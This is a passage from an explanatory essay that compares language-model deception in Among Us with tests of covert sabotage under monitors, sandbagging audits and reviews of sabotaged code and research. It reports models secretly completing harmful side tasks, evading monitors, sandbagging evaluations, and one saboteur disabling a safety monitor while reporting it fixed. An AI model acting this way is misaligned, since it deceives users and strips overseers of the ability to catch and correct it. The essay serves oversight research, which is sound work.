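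The judge then labeled the 576 matches in which the three best and three worst impostor models played impostor. The largest difference was in faked tasks, which averaged 12.64 per match for the best three and 1.91 for the worst three, a 6.6-fold gap. Across the six models, faked tasks correlated with win rate at +0.72. This is the most interesting evidence for non-verbal deception, because faking a task doesn't involve killing anyone.

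It is also very uncertain. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of +0.72 runs from about −0.22 to +0.97. Choosing models from the two ends of the ranking also tends to exaggerate a correlation. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they use these figures mainly to compare acts with one another.

Individual matches don't clearly support it either. As the table shows, the correlation between faking tasks and winning was −0.07 in the first experiment and +0.17 in the second. The second figure pools matches from six models, so it may partly reflect that the models that faked the most tasks were good impostors overall. It doesn't show that a given model won more often in matches where it faked more.

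Another explanation is that better models followed the prompt's advice. During the task phase, an impostor can mainly kill, report a body, fake a task or explore, and the prompt recommends mixing in fake tasks. The worst three models explored more than the best three (9.66 times per match, against 6.90) and rarely faked tasks. A model that follows good advice about fake tasks might also follow good advice about when to kill.

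The published correlations are with winning, but the software could support a more direct test because it keeps a score of how suspicious each player is of every other player. Researchers could check whether crewmates who had watched an impostor fake a task became less suspicious of the impostor than those who hadn't.

### Two winning styles

The best impostors played in different ways. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 71% of its matches as impostor, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite won 66%. Camouflage made up nearly two fifths of their deceptive acts, and they faked 15 to 18 tasks per match. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 won 67% while faking only 3.8 tasks per match. Falsification made up 43% of its acts, mostly accusing crewmates and backing up the other impostor. The 6.6-fold gap in faked tasks is therefore mostly between the two Gemini models and the other models.

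Ahn and colleagues conclude that there is more than one way to win, which seems right. But the mix of acts doesn't explain why Kimi K2.5 won so often. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same mix, with 43.5% falsification and 25.8% camouflage against Kimi's 43.2% and 25.3%, but won only 36.5% of its matches. The difference could lie in how well each model carried out the acts, which a count of accusations or alibis doesn't measure. Qwen3.5-9B told one meeting, "I am James, I am the Imposter," and in another match it delayed a kill because it saw two witnesses who didn't exist.

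More careful play can also reduce an impostor's chance of winning. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reason for longer before acting, its win rate as impostor fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. Its plans showed it repeatedly waiting for a moment without witnesses while the crew continued its tasks. Three of its five wins came from reaching the step limit. This was one model in one setup, but because the researchers deliberately changed how long it reasoned, the result is better evidence of cause than the correlations. It suggests that impostors do better when they kill quickly enough to beat the crew's progress, even at some risk of being seen.

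Ahn and colleagues warn that their results are "game-bounded." Efficient movement, and even faking tasks, may reflect good play instead of a general ability to deceive. They consider speech and decisions about reporting bodies to be aimed more directly at other players' beliefs. All of these acts are less strongly linked to winning than checking for witnesses and fleeing after a kill. This fits the possibility that the most successful acts in the game are not the best measures of deception.

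The researchers also compared impostor win rates with scores on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure. If honest models made worse impostors, the correlation should be negative. Across the 12 models, it was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. MASK scores don't appear to predict impostor performance well, though 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

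### Faking a task and sabotaging a job

Of the 23 acts, faking a task comes closest to covert sabotage. The impostor appears to be doing a crewmate's work and doesn't have to say anything false. This is repackaging, or disguising something as harmless, in Barton Whaley's theory of military deception, one of three theories the researchers used to classify the acts. The agent that discards valid sales records in one step of a data pipeline does much the same when it presents the program as sound work.

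But an impostor at a wiring panel is only pretending to work. Faking a task doesn't harm the crew, because the impostor has no real tasks, and the act only has to look right to a crewmate who happens to see it. The harm comes from a kill somewhere else. In the pipeline, the agent has to write a program good enough for the user to accept, and the harm is in that program, which the user may run every week and can inspect long after the agent has finished.

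A closer equivalent to the fake task would be an agent that spends an hour running commands that look like tests but check nothing. That takes little engineering skill and does not damage the program. The Gemini models could fake more than a dozen tasks in a match by repeatedly picking the same option from a short menu, which is very weak evidence of whether they could build a working pipeline with a hidden flaw.

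## How is covert sabotage under a monitor tested, and how well do models do?

An agent in a side-task evaluation needs to be technically skilled as well as good at concealment, unlike an impostor faking a task. Anthropic reported results from such tests in its system cards for four models between April and September 2026. In every test, most attempts failed. Scores rose sharply in September, probably in large part because Anthropic had changed the test.

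### One run, step by step

SHADE-Arena puts the agent in a simulated environment. In LinuxArena, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp, the agent operates a real Linux machine. Its main task there is software engineering or system administration, and Anthropic gives weakening a firewall rule as an example of a side task.

The experimenters give the agent both tasks and tell it to avoid suspicion. For the sales pipeline, the main task would be to produce the weekly totals and the side task would be to drop some valid records. As the agent works, the software logs its messages, its commands and their results.

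Recent Claude models can also reason in writing before they act (Anthropic calls this extended thinking). In the standard condition, the monitor reads this reasoning and everything else, as it would when Anthropic monitors its models at work, and Anthropic warns the agent about this in the prompt. In the "hidden scratchpad" condition, the monitor sees only what a user would see. Anthropic treats the hidden condition as an upper bound, since a real monitor would have more information. The experimenters can also vary the thinking budget (how much the agent may reason) or turn extended thinking off.

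After the agent finishes, the monitor, another Claude model, reasons about the whole record and then scores it against the threshold. (Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes would use the agent's activations instead.) The experimenters check separately whether the agent completed the side task. They also need to measure the monitor's false-positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would give every model a stealth rate of zero. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of about 2% on runs where the agent had only a main task. It did not report one with the September scores, which came from a different monitor.

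Anthropic calculates the share of successful attempts at each of 24 SHADE-Arena tasks and averages the 24 shares to get the final score. An agent that succeeded every time at one task and never at the others would score 1/24, or about 4.2%. A score of 4% could therefore mean that the agent has a small chance of success at any task, or that the monitor consistently misses the sabotage in one of them. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5's successes cluster in a small number of tasks.

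The published error bars don't always account for the choice of tasks. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic resampled the tasks, so the error bars indicate how much the score might change with 24 other tasks of the same kind. For Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it resampled the attempts, so they indicate only how much the score might change if it ran the same 24 tasks again.

### Separating ability from concealment

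If a stealth success requires both tasks, three things have to happen, and the probability is a product:

*P*(stealth success) = *P*(main task done) × *P*(side task done, given the main task) × *P*(not flagged, given both)

Suppose an agent completes the main task in 80% of runs. It also completes the side task in half of those runs, and the monitor fails to flag 30% of the runs in which the agent completes both. The agent's stealth rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12.

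Another agent could get the same 12% if it also completed the main task in 80% of runs, but completed the side task in only 15% of those and was never flagged when it did both. This agent conceals its work perfectly, but weak technical ability limits its score. A third agent could get 12% by completing both tasks in every run but going unflagged in only 12% of them, because it is technically excellent but bad at hiding. Better technical ability could take the second agent's score most of the way to 100%, while the third can improve only if it conceals its work better or faces a worse monitor.

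Refusals can also lower the score of a model that is skilled enough to complete the side task. Claude Mythos Preview refused more often than other models on some tasks involving weapons, data theft or disabling monitoring. Anthropic found that prompts that reduced these refusals didn't raise its stealth rate. No model in the comparison had any stealth successes on the tasks that Mythos Preview refused, so the refusals probably had little effect on its score.

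The factors aren't entirely separate skills either. A failed attempt at the side task still appears in the record, and in some of the April tests the monitor flagged more runs than the number in which the agent completed the side task. An agent that fails less often might therefore be caught less often without being any more cunning.

Anthropic's more recent definition of a stealth success leaves out the main task and requires only that the model complete the side task and evade the monitor. On LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts and had a stealth rate of about 22%, so the monitor missed roughly 0.22/0.5, or 44%, of the completed side tasks. Opus 5 completed the side task more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts, leaving Opus 5 with a stealth rate below 1% on LinuxArena in July. Its low score therefore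 reflects its concealment against that monitor more than its engineering.

### Scores from April to September 2026

The table gives stealth rates from tests in which the monitor could read everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Minimal-LinuxBench is Anthropic's adaptation of LinuxBench, an earlier set of tasks from Redwood Research, and LinuxArena appears to be its successor.

| Month | Model tested | Monitor | SHADE-Arena | Linux tasks |
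|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 4–5% | No clear difference from Opus 4.6 (Minimal-LinuxBench) |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 4.6 | Near zero; 9.2% with an optimized prompt | Zero (Minimal-LinuxBench) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.6 | 4–5% | Below 1% (LinuxArena) |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | 16–17% | 13% with extended thinking, 22% without (LinuxArena) |

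For the April test, Anthropic had already replaced the previous monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, with one based on Opus 4.6. The new monitor reasons about the record before scoring it, which was closer to the monitoring Anthropic actually used. Mythos Preview had a stealth rate of 4–5%, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its lead was modest when the thinking budget was small or the model's reasoning was hidden from the monitor. With the largest budget, Opus 4.6 attempted the side task in more than 90% of runs and its stealth rate fell to zero.

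For Minimal-LinuxBench, Anthropic sampled 200 of 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks and turned extended thinking off. Mythos Preview completed the side task in 69 of the 200 pairs (about 35%). That figure includes side tasks the monitor caught, so it isn't a stealth rate. The error bars for stealth were so wide that the results showed only that Mythos Preview was not dramatically better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic took the April results together as "moderately strong evidence" that the model couldn't perform complex covert tasks reliably.

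In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a more capable model overall, in the same SHADE-Arena setup. Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run and was the only model that never refused under extended thinking, but its stealth rate was near zero when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, the rate was 14.4%, about the same as Mythos Preview's 15.5%. Most of the monitor's advantage over Mythos 5 therefore came from access to its reasoning, so the near-zero rate is reassuring only as long as that reasoning remains informative.

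Anthropic then ran an automated search for a more effective prompt, which raised Mythos 5's stealth rate with visible reasoning to 9.2%. Anthropic concluded that the near-zero score had underestimated the model, but found that even the improved score didn't clearly exceed what Mythos Preview had achieved without a prompt search.

The June figures for Minimal-LinuxBench aren't comparable with April's, because Anthropic left extended thinking on in June. In the June results, Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, and it scored zero against the monitor Anthropic was using in practice. Anthropic used two monitors and describes the difference between them inconsistently. In the text, the difference is whether the monitor reasons before scoring, but in the chart caption it is whether the monitor can see the agent's reasoning.

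In July, Anthropic described Opus 5's score of 4–5% as moderately above earlier Opus models but "well below Mythos Preview". Yet Mythos Preview's published score three months earlier was also 4–5%. It must have risen since then, and Anthropic doesn't say why, so comparing scores within one system card is much safer than comparing them across cards.

The September test changed the most. Anthropic upgraded the monitor to Opus 4.8 and gave it the prompt the company uses to monitor its internal agents. It also ran an automated search for prompts that produced high stealth rates, tried each one on every model, and reported the best result for each model in each condition. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 had a stealth rate of 16–17% with visible reasoning, which matched Mythos Preview, and about 25% with hidden reasoning, which was slightly below Mythos Preview. On LinuxArena, it had the highest stealth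 rate of any model Anthropic had released.

#### Is there a trend?

The stealth rates in the SHADE-Arena column roughly quadruple in five months, most likely because of the prompts. Mythos Preview rose from 4–5% in April to 16–17% in September, although it was the same model and faced a newer monitor. On LinuxArena, Anthropic says the prompt search accounted for much of the result and markedly raised the stealth rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero.

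Under the September conditions, the newest model matched one from April on SHADE-Arena and beat it on LinuxArena. This is some evidence that covert ability is rising, but far weaker evidence than the table suggests. The increase for Mythos Preview is in a way more worrying, because its April score understated what it could do with better prompts, and someone might later find better prompts than September's.

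Reporting the best of several prompts tends to inflate the score. Even if five prompts were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and its score would usually be above the true rate. This bias is acceptable for estimating a worst case, but it makes the September figures a bad estimate of what a model would do with an ordinary prompt. The prompt search also helped Mythos 5.1 most on LinuxArena and Opus 4.8 least, so part of Mythos 5.1's lead may come from prompts that suited it better than other models.

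Anthropic treated the results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor, and noted that a large majority of attempts still failed in every LinuxArena setting. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to these scores. Later in September, it kept the assessment at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

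### From one sabotage test to another

If covert sabotage is a single skill, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. The results for Mythos 5 don't fit this well. Anthropic found it worse than Mythos Preview on both SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version on a different set of tasks, ControlArena. According to Anthropic's system card, AISI found that version better than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 at completing harmful side tasks undetected.

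AISI also used different monitors. Against a weak monitor that judged the agent by its actions, Mythos 5 completed the side task in more than 60% of runs, and the monitor's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some cases. Anthropic thinks differences in the tasks and monitoring setups most likely explain the disagreement.

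Changing the monitor could be enough to reverse two agents' ranking. If agent A completes the side task in 60% of runs and agent B in 40%, a weak monitor that misses 90% of the completed side tasks for both gives A a stealth rate of 54% and B 36%. A stronger monitor that misses 5% of A's and 20% of B's gives A 3% and B 8%. The ranking reverses because the stealth rate depends mostly on ability to do the side task when the monitor is weak, and mostly on ability to hide it when the monitor is strong. Mythos 5 looks a lot like agent A. It attempted nearly every side task on SHADE-Arena, and the monitor caught essentially every attempt when it could read the reasoning.

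AISI warned that it had used simple tasks, had made only limited efforts to get the best performance from the models and monitors, and had not copied Anthropic's actual monitoring, so its ranking isn't necessarily the more accurate one. But anyone trying to predict sabotage from game ratings would have to specify which of these rankings they meant to predict.

The standard test requires an agent to attempt the side task every time, whereas a real saboteur could wait for a good opportunity. Anthropic therefore gave a version of Mythos Preview prompts telling it to proceed only when it was confident of escaping detection. On SHADE-Arena, it made fewer attempts, and a larger share of them went undetected. With the strictest prompt, it attempted only one task, on which the monitor consistently failed to catch it. On Minimal-LinuxBench, it also made fewer attempts, but it chose the wrong tasks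 and a smaller share went undetected. Anthropic had refined the prompts on SHADE-Arena, so they may have suited those tasks without improving the model's judgment in general.

Training carried over somewhat better. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos 5 on its own successful runs from Minimal-LinuxBench and then tested it on SHADE-Arena. Its stealth rate with visible reasoning rose significantly above the near-zero baseline, though less than with the optimized prompt, and it declined the side task more often. So the two tests share some skill, but the transfer is partial even though both involve an agent, a hidden task and a monitor. Among Us differs from both tests much more than they differ from each other.

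### Keeping a secret under questioning

Anthropic also runs a test that is closer to a meeting in a social deduction game. The experimenters give a model a secret password and tell it never to reveal the password, even in its reasoning. A second model then questions the first over many turns and tries to extract the password. The first model has no other task, so engineering ability hardly matters.

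In April, Anthropic ran 50 investigations per model and found that Opus 4.6 was best at keeping a password secret under questioning, although Mythos Preview had a higher stealth rate on SHADE-Arena. In June, Anthropic ran 150 investigations per model with a newer model asking the questions. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 held out longest, but none of the models was particularly robust over a long conversation. That same month, Mythos 5 scored near zero at covert side tasks when its reasoning was visible.

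This is weak evidence that resisting questions and hiding sabotage are different skills. It rests on a handful of models, and the June ranking changed when Anthropic compared the models turn by turn instead of over whole conversations. The password test also leaves out much of what an impostor does, because the model only has to withhold a word, whereas an impostor has to give the other players a believable account of itself.

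### Sabotage on instruction

In all of these tests, the experimenters tell the model to sabotage and to hide it, so a stealth rate measures ability, not propensity. It measures ability accurately only if the model makes a full effort. A model could sandbag by sabotaging badly on purpose, and so appear easy to monitor. Fine-tuning a model for the task can make it harder for the model to hold back. Anthropic hadn't done this with Mythos Preview, and it listed possible sandbagging among its reasons for having only moderate confidence in the April results. It also acknowledged that the tests didn't closely match the covert tasks it was most concerned about.

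A model that recognizes a test can sandbag more easily. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real settings harder to predict. Such suspicion makes a low stealth rate less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model is holding back.

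The other main limitation is that Anthropic is testing its own models. It picks the tasks, the prompts, the monitor and the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Its monitors are also Claude models, which might overlook the same things as the agent. Anthropic checks whether its models grade a record more leniently when told that Claude produced it, and found a bias of only 0.1 points out of 10 in Mythos 5.1. But that model wasn't the monitor in these tests, and a monitor could share the agent's weaknesses without favoring it.

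Anthropic didn't report only the most flattering results. Its prompt search made several of its models look more dangerous, and it published AISI's finding that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. But AISI depended on Anthropic for access to the model before release, and it used different tasks and monitors. AISI's results are a useful second opinion on Mythos 5, but they don't independently confirm any of the scores in the table.

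## How often do reviewers catch sabotaged code, research and evaluations?

The monitors in Anthropic's side-task tests score the record of a single run. People and models also review finished work, such as code changes, research reports and test results. In recent studies, AI reviewers caught about nine in ten flaws planted in code, while people auditing sabotaged research fully identified about one planted flaw in six.

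### Code

Code review unrelated to sabotage gives a useful baseline. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real changes to widely used programs, including the Firefox browser. Nearly all had introduced a security vulnerability by accident, and developers had accepted them without noticing. Eight AI models reviewed each change with access to the rest of the program but no hint about the flaw. Another model then gave credit only to reports that explained the actual cause.

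The best reviewer found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities and the worst found 32.5%. There were 23 that no model found. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who acted on such a report might fix something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place. Yang and colleagues did not treat every report that didn't match the known vulnerability as a false alarm, because a code change can contain other real flaws.

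*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 vulnerabilities that other AI agents had planted in open-source code. This doesn't show that planted flaws are easier to find than accidental ones, because the tests for the two kinds of flaw use different programs and mostly different reviewers. To count a success, one test also requires a correct explanation, while the other requires a repair that stops a working attack.

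Both tests have a definite answer, since an attack on the program either works or doesn't, but a research project can go wrong in ways that no single test would reveal.

### Research

Redwood Research's Auditing Sabotage Bench, from earlier in 2026, tests whether auditors can find sabotage in machine-learning codebases. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the benchmark, note in a broader study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, that such tests can restrict the saboteur too much. The benchmark's code also comes from published work, so an AI auditor may remember the correct version from its training.

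To avoid both problems, they had a human researcher carry out new projects as a stand-in for a capable AI saboteur. The researcher first made an honest attempt at each of ten questions in AI safety, such as whether prompting a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behavior. The researcher then repeated nine of the projects, three of them twice, aiming for a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The researcher knew the honest results in advance, a considerable advantage that a real saboteur might not have.

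Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of these records, spending 90 minutes on each. They could read the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands. In the main version of the study they also received two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, and they could use other AI agents and run their own experiments. They could not see the researcher's private thoughts or conversations with coding agents. The experimenters told them that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

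The auditors did barely better than guessing. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.77. The table shows how many audits an overseer would have flagged at three thresholds.

| Flag if the estimated chance of sabotage is at least | Audits of sabotaged projects flagged | Audits of honest projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
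| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |

A higher threshold didn't help much. When auditors were at least 70% sure of sabotage, the work was about as likely to be honest as sabotaged. The average squared error of their estimates was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Shenoy and colleagues also asked the auditors to name up to five specific flaws. The researcher had planted 33, of which 17 were major, meaning that leaving them uncorrected would badly distort the main conclusion. Auditors fully identified a flaw in the work they reviewed 17% of the time and partly identified it another 9%. No human auditor found 16 of the 33 even in part. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major ones, so an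 overseer who corrected only what they found would still have had a misleading result.

AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, although the differences are within the margin of error, only narrowly so for identifying flaws. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. Neither model could run experiments.

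The human auditors also seem to have made poor use of the AI audits they received. With half credit for partial answers, a single Opus 4.8 audit scored 27.9% on major flaws, and taking the better answer from each pair of audits would have scored 38.2%. Human auditors who had read these audits scored 25.2%. The audits often contained correct diagnoses but also many wrong ones, and the human auditors had to decide which to believe. Better auditing tools might therefore help more by testing suspicions than by producing more of them. All the human and AI audits together failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws.

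#### An earlier study with AI saboteurs

In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), AI models were both the saboteurs and the reviewers. The saboteurs worked on 16 machine-learning tasks, such as sorting book reviews into positive and negative, and had instructions to underperform without arousing suspicion. A reviewer read the record of the work and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10. It couldn't see the saboteur's secret planning or how well the finished program performed.

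The monitors caught few saboteurs at the low false-positive rates an overseer could tolerate (Anthropic gives 5% as an example). In one condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its results to the normal level of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without looking more suspicious than that model did when working honestly. A reviewer used to the older model's work would have had little reason to object. Anthropic thought people would have noticed the sabotage. That may be right for those models, but the human auditors' results in 2026 make it risky to assume the same of a more skilled saboteur.

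Monitors were more useful for comparing several attempts at the same task. When they picked the least suspicious of five records, they chose an honest one about 1.5 to 3 times as often as random choice would have. An overseer who can have a job done several times might therefore benefit from a monitor that is too inaccurate to judge a single attempt.

Anthropic also ran a preliminary experiment in which persuasion mattered more. A judge model had to choose the better of two programs after reading the code and a written case for each. When the writer deliberately undersold the better program, judges picked the worse one much more often. Honest explanations didn't seem to help the weaker judges, so Anthropic concluded that the best defense in this setup was to ignore the explanations. Crewmates in Among Us can't ignore an impostor's alibi in the same way, because testimony is often their only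 evidence, whereas a reviewer usually has the work itself.

### Evaluations

A model can also sabotage an evaluation by sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could detect it. A red team, whose job was to fool the investigators, prepared five models. Two performed like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, one on many of the tests and the other only on a cybersecurity test. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as occasionally switching languages while reasoning.

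A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and probed the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and named the model that sandbagged most widely as the only one fit to deploy.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. This raised its score to two out of five. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but it became less sure about the other sandbagger, which it had correctly identified earlier. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught that sandbagger too if there had been time to train the model on the cybersecurity test.

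Training the sandbaggers on a single correct example of how to answer an evaluation question restored their full performance on that evaluation. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This remedy may also be less effective against a model that sandbags without having been trained to, since the red team trained these two models to do it.

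One of the honest models was a small model with extra layers that did nothing but make it look larger. Its low scores were genuine, but the blue team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Investigators who don't know how capable a model should be can mistake real inability for sandbagging.

### An audit of overt saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditing agent placed the models in simulated situations, producing about 2,100 records. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the agent's reports and records. He didn't know which models were which.

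He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases.

On its own, the auditing agent identified only one saboteur. It almost always noticed sabotage in individual records, but this evidence disappeared from its summaries and average scores because all five models, including the benign ones, often behaved oddly. Bowman found the other two by reading the records the agent had rated most concerning. In one, a saboteur that had been asked to repair a safety monitor turned off its detection of misbehavior and reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, the model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

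Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They don't claim it would detect a model that hides its sabotage or behaves well whenever it suspects an audit. They say detection would be much harder if a model's harmful actions looked like honest mistakes.

### Sabotage or honest mistake?

Before the audit, Treutlein and colleagues had an AI grader look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it flagged benign models' work too. When they told it to look only for clear signs, such as a stated intention to do harm or a destructive act that no mistake could explain, it found none in the benign models' work. If a saboteur avoids clear signs, the reviewer can find only the kinds of flaws that also appear in honest work.

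Suppose an agent writes 1,000 data pipelines and sabotages 10 of them by making them discard valid sales records, and that one in ten of the other 990, or 99, has the same bug by accident. A perfect reviewer would find the bug in 109 pipelines, only 10 of which were sabotaged. Finding the bug in a pipeline therefore raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 9%, but an accident is still much more likely.

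Auditors of the research projects had trouble telling sabotage from honest mistakes. In one sabotaged project, an auditor fully identified the planted flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. That could have been a reasonable judgment, because the honest projects could contain errors too. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately allowed this so that auditors would have to distinguish sabotage from a genuine attempt that had gone wrong.

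Auditors were hardly more suspicious of projects whose conclusions had moved further from the honest result (a correlation of 0.10 across the 12 sabotaged projects). An unexpected result is also a weak sign of sabotage, because honest results are hard to predict. When researchers tried to predict them for six of the projects, only about 40% of their answers were fully correct.

As with monitors, false alarms are a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. If *p* is the share of projects that are sabotaged, *t* the share of those that an auditor flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

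share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At the 50% threshold, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 35% to about 0.55%, or one honest project in 180. These figures are only an illustration, because auditors who knew that sabotage was rare would probably flag fewer projects.

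Players of a social deduction game can learn at the end who the impostors were and check their accusations. Someone who finds a bug in real work may never learn whether it was deliberate, so reviewers have difficulty improving with practice or even knowing how often they are wrong. Feedback may not be enough for them to improve, since the research auditors learned the truth after each audit but did no better in later audits than in earlier ones. However, few of them completed enough audits for a reliable comparison.

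A reviewer doesn't always need to know whether an agent caused a problem on purpose. The user of the sales pipeline can restore the missing records either way, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging without first establishing that it exists. Intention matters when an overseer has to decide whether to keep using the agent, or whether to recheck everything else it has done.

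The best evidence that an agent is failing on purpose may come from comparing its performance across many jobs. An agent that makes honest mistakes shouldn't make more of them on equally difficult work just because the work would help a particular project. Shenoy and colleagues cite an OpenAI comparison in which GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research than when otherwise matched tasks were not. Such a gap could reveal a problem even if every individual failure had an innocent explanation. But Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditors haven't yet been effective at investigating average performance in this way.

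### Does access explain the different results?

The studies gave reviewers very different material.

| Study | What was under review | What the reviewers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPRBench, from Yang and colleagues | Accidental flaws in code | The change and the whole program | 33–78% of flaws explained |
| *CyberDual* | Planted flaws in code | The change, the program and tools to run it | 85–91% of flaws caught |
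| Anthropic | Records of machine-learning work | The record, without secret planning or the program's score | Few saboteurs caught at a low false-positive rate |
| Taylor and colleagues | Five models, two sandbagging | Transcripts and the models themselves; later, permission to train them | 1 of 5 classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Five models, three overt saboteurs | About 2,100 records, including the models' reasoning | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
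| Shenoy and colleagues | 22 research projects, 12 sabotaged | Report, code, results and log; people could also run experiments | AUROC of 0.59 for people and up to 0.74 for AI |

The amount of access doesn't explain the differences. The human research auditors had a detailed log and could run any experiment, but they did poorly, and the best AI auditors apparently did better with less access. The blue team lost badly despite having the models themselves and 160 hours, while Bowman succeeded in two hours.

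How hard the saboteur tried to hide is a better explanation. The models Bowman was looking for had no training in concealment, whereas the red team and the human saboteur were trying to defeat the people checking them. Bowman also had many records of each model's behavior, so a few blatant acts were enough to catch it. A research auditor had one project and no other work by the same agent to compare it with. None of these studies varied concealment and access to records separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

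The kind of access reviewers have could still matter. In Anthropic's side-task tests, the monitor was much better at catching Claude Mythos 5 when it could read the agent's reasoning. The research auditors had no record of the saboteur's reasoning, because the saboteur was a person. Bowman could read the models' reasoning, some of which was incriminating, but he also found explicit acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs. Extra time seems to have helped the research auditors less. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, an increase that could be due to chance.

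The reviewer's ability also matters. Across the nine AI models that audited the research projects, a general capability index had a 0.84 correlation with the number of planted flaws a model identified. Nine related models aren't enough to establish a general rule. But the correlation is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 2025 results to current monitors, although saboteurs will presumably improve as well.

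The saboteur in the research study had to attack every time, as in Anthropic's standard side-task test. This may have made the sabotage easier to find than it would be in practice. After each attack, the researcher who carried it out rated how easy it would be to detect. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the flaws in the two attacks rated hardest to detect, although human auditors were no less suspicious of those projects than of the others.

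## Does willingness to deceive in a game imply willingness to sabotage?

In most of the sabotage tests described so far, someone had instructed or trained the saboteur to do harm. Models deceive so often in games that their play could be taken as evidence of propensity, or how readily they would misbehave unprompted.

We can infer very little about a model's propensity to sabotage from its deception in an assigned traitor role, because the rules permit deception and the other players accepted it by joining the game. The impostor's false alibi about Medbay breaks no promise, and a model that refused to give one would just be playing badly. The user of the sales pipeline, by contrast, has asked for accurate totals and hasn't agreed to any deception, so an agent that secretly discards records is working against the person it is supposed to serve.

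Tests in which nobody tells the model to deceive provide better evidence. Researchers have run such tests in games and in simulated research jobs, with very different results.

### Letting models choose to defect

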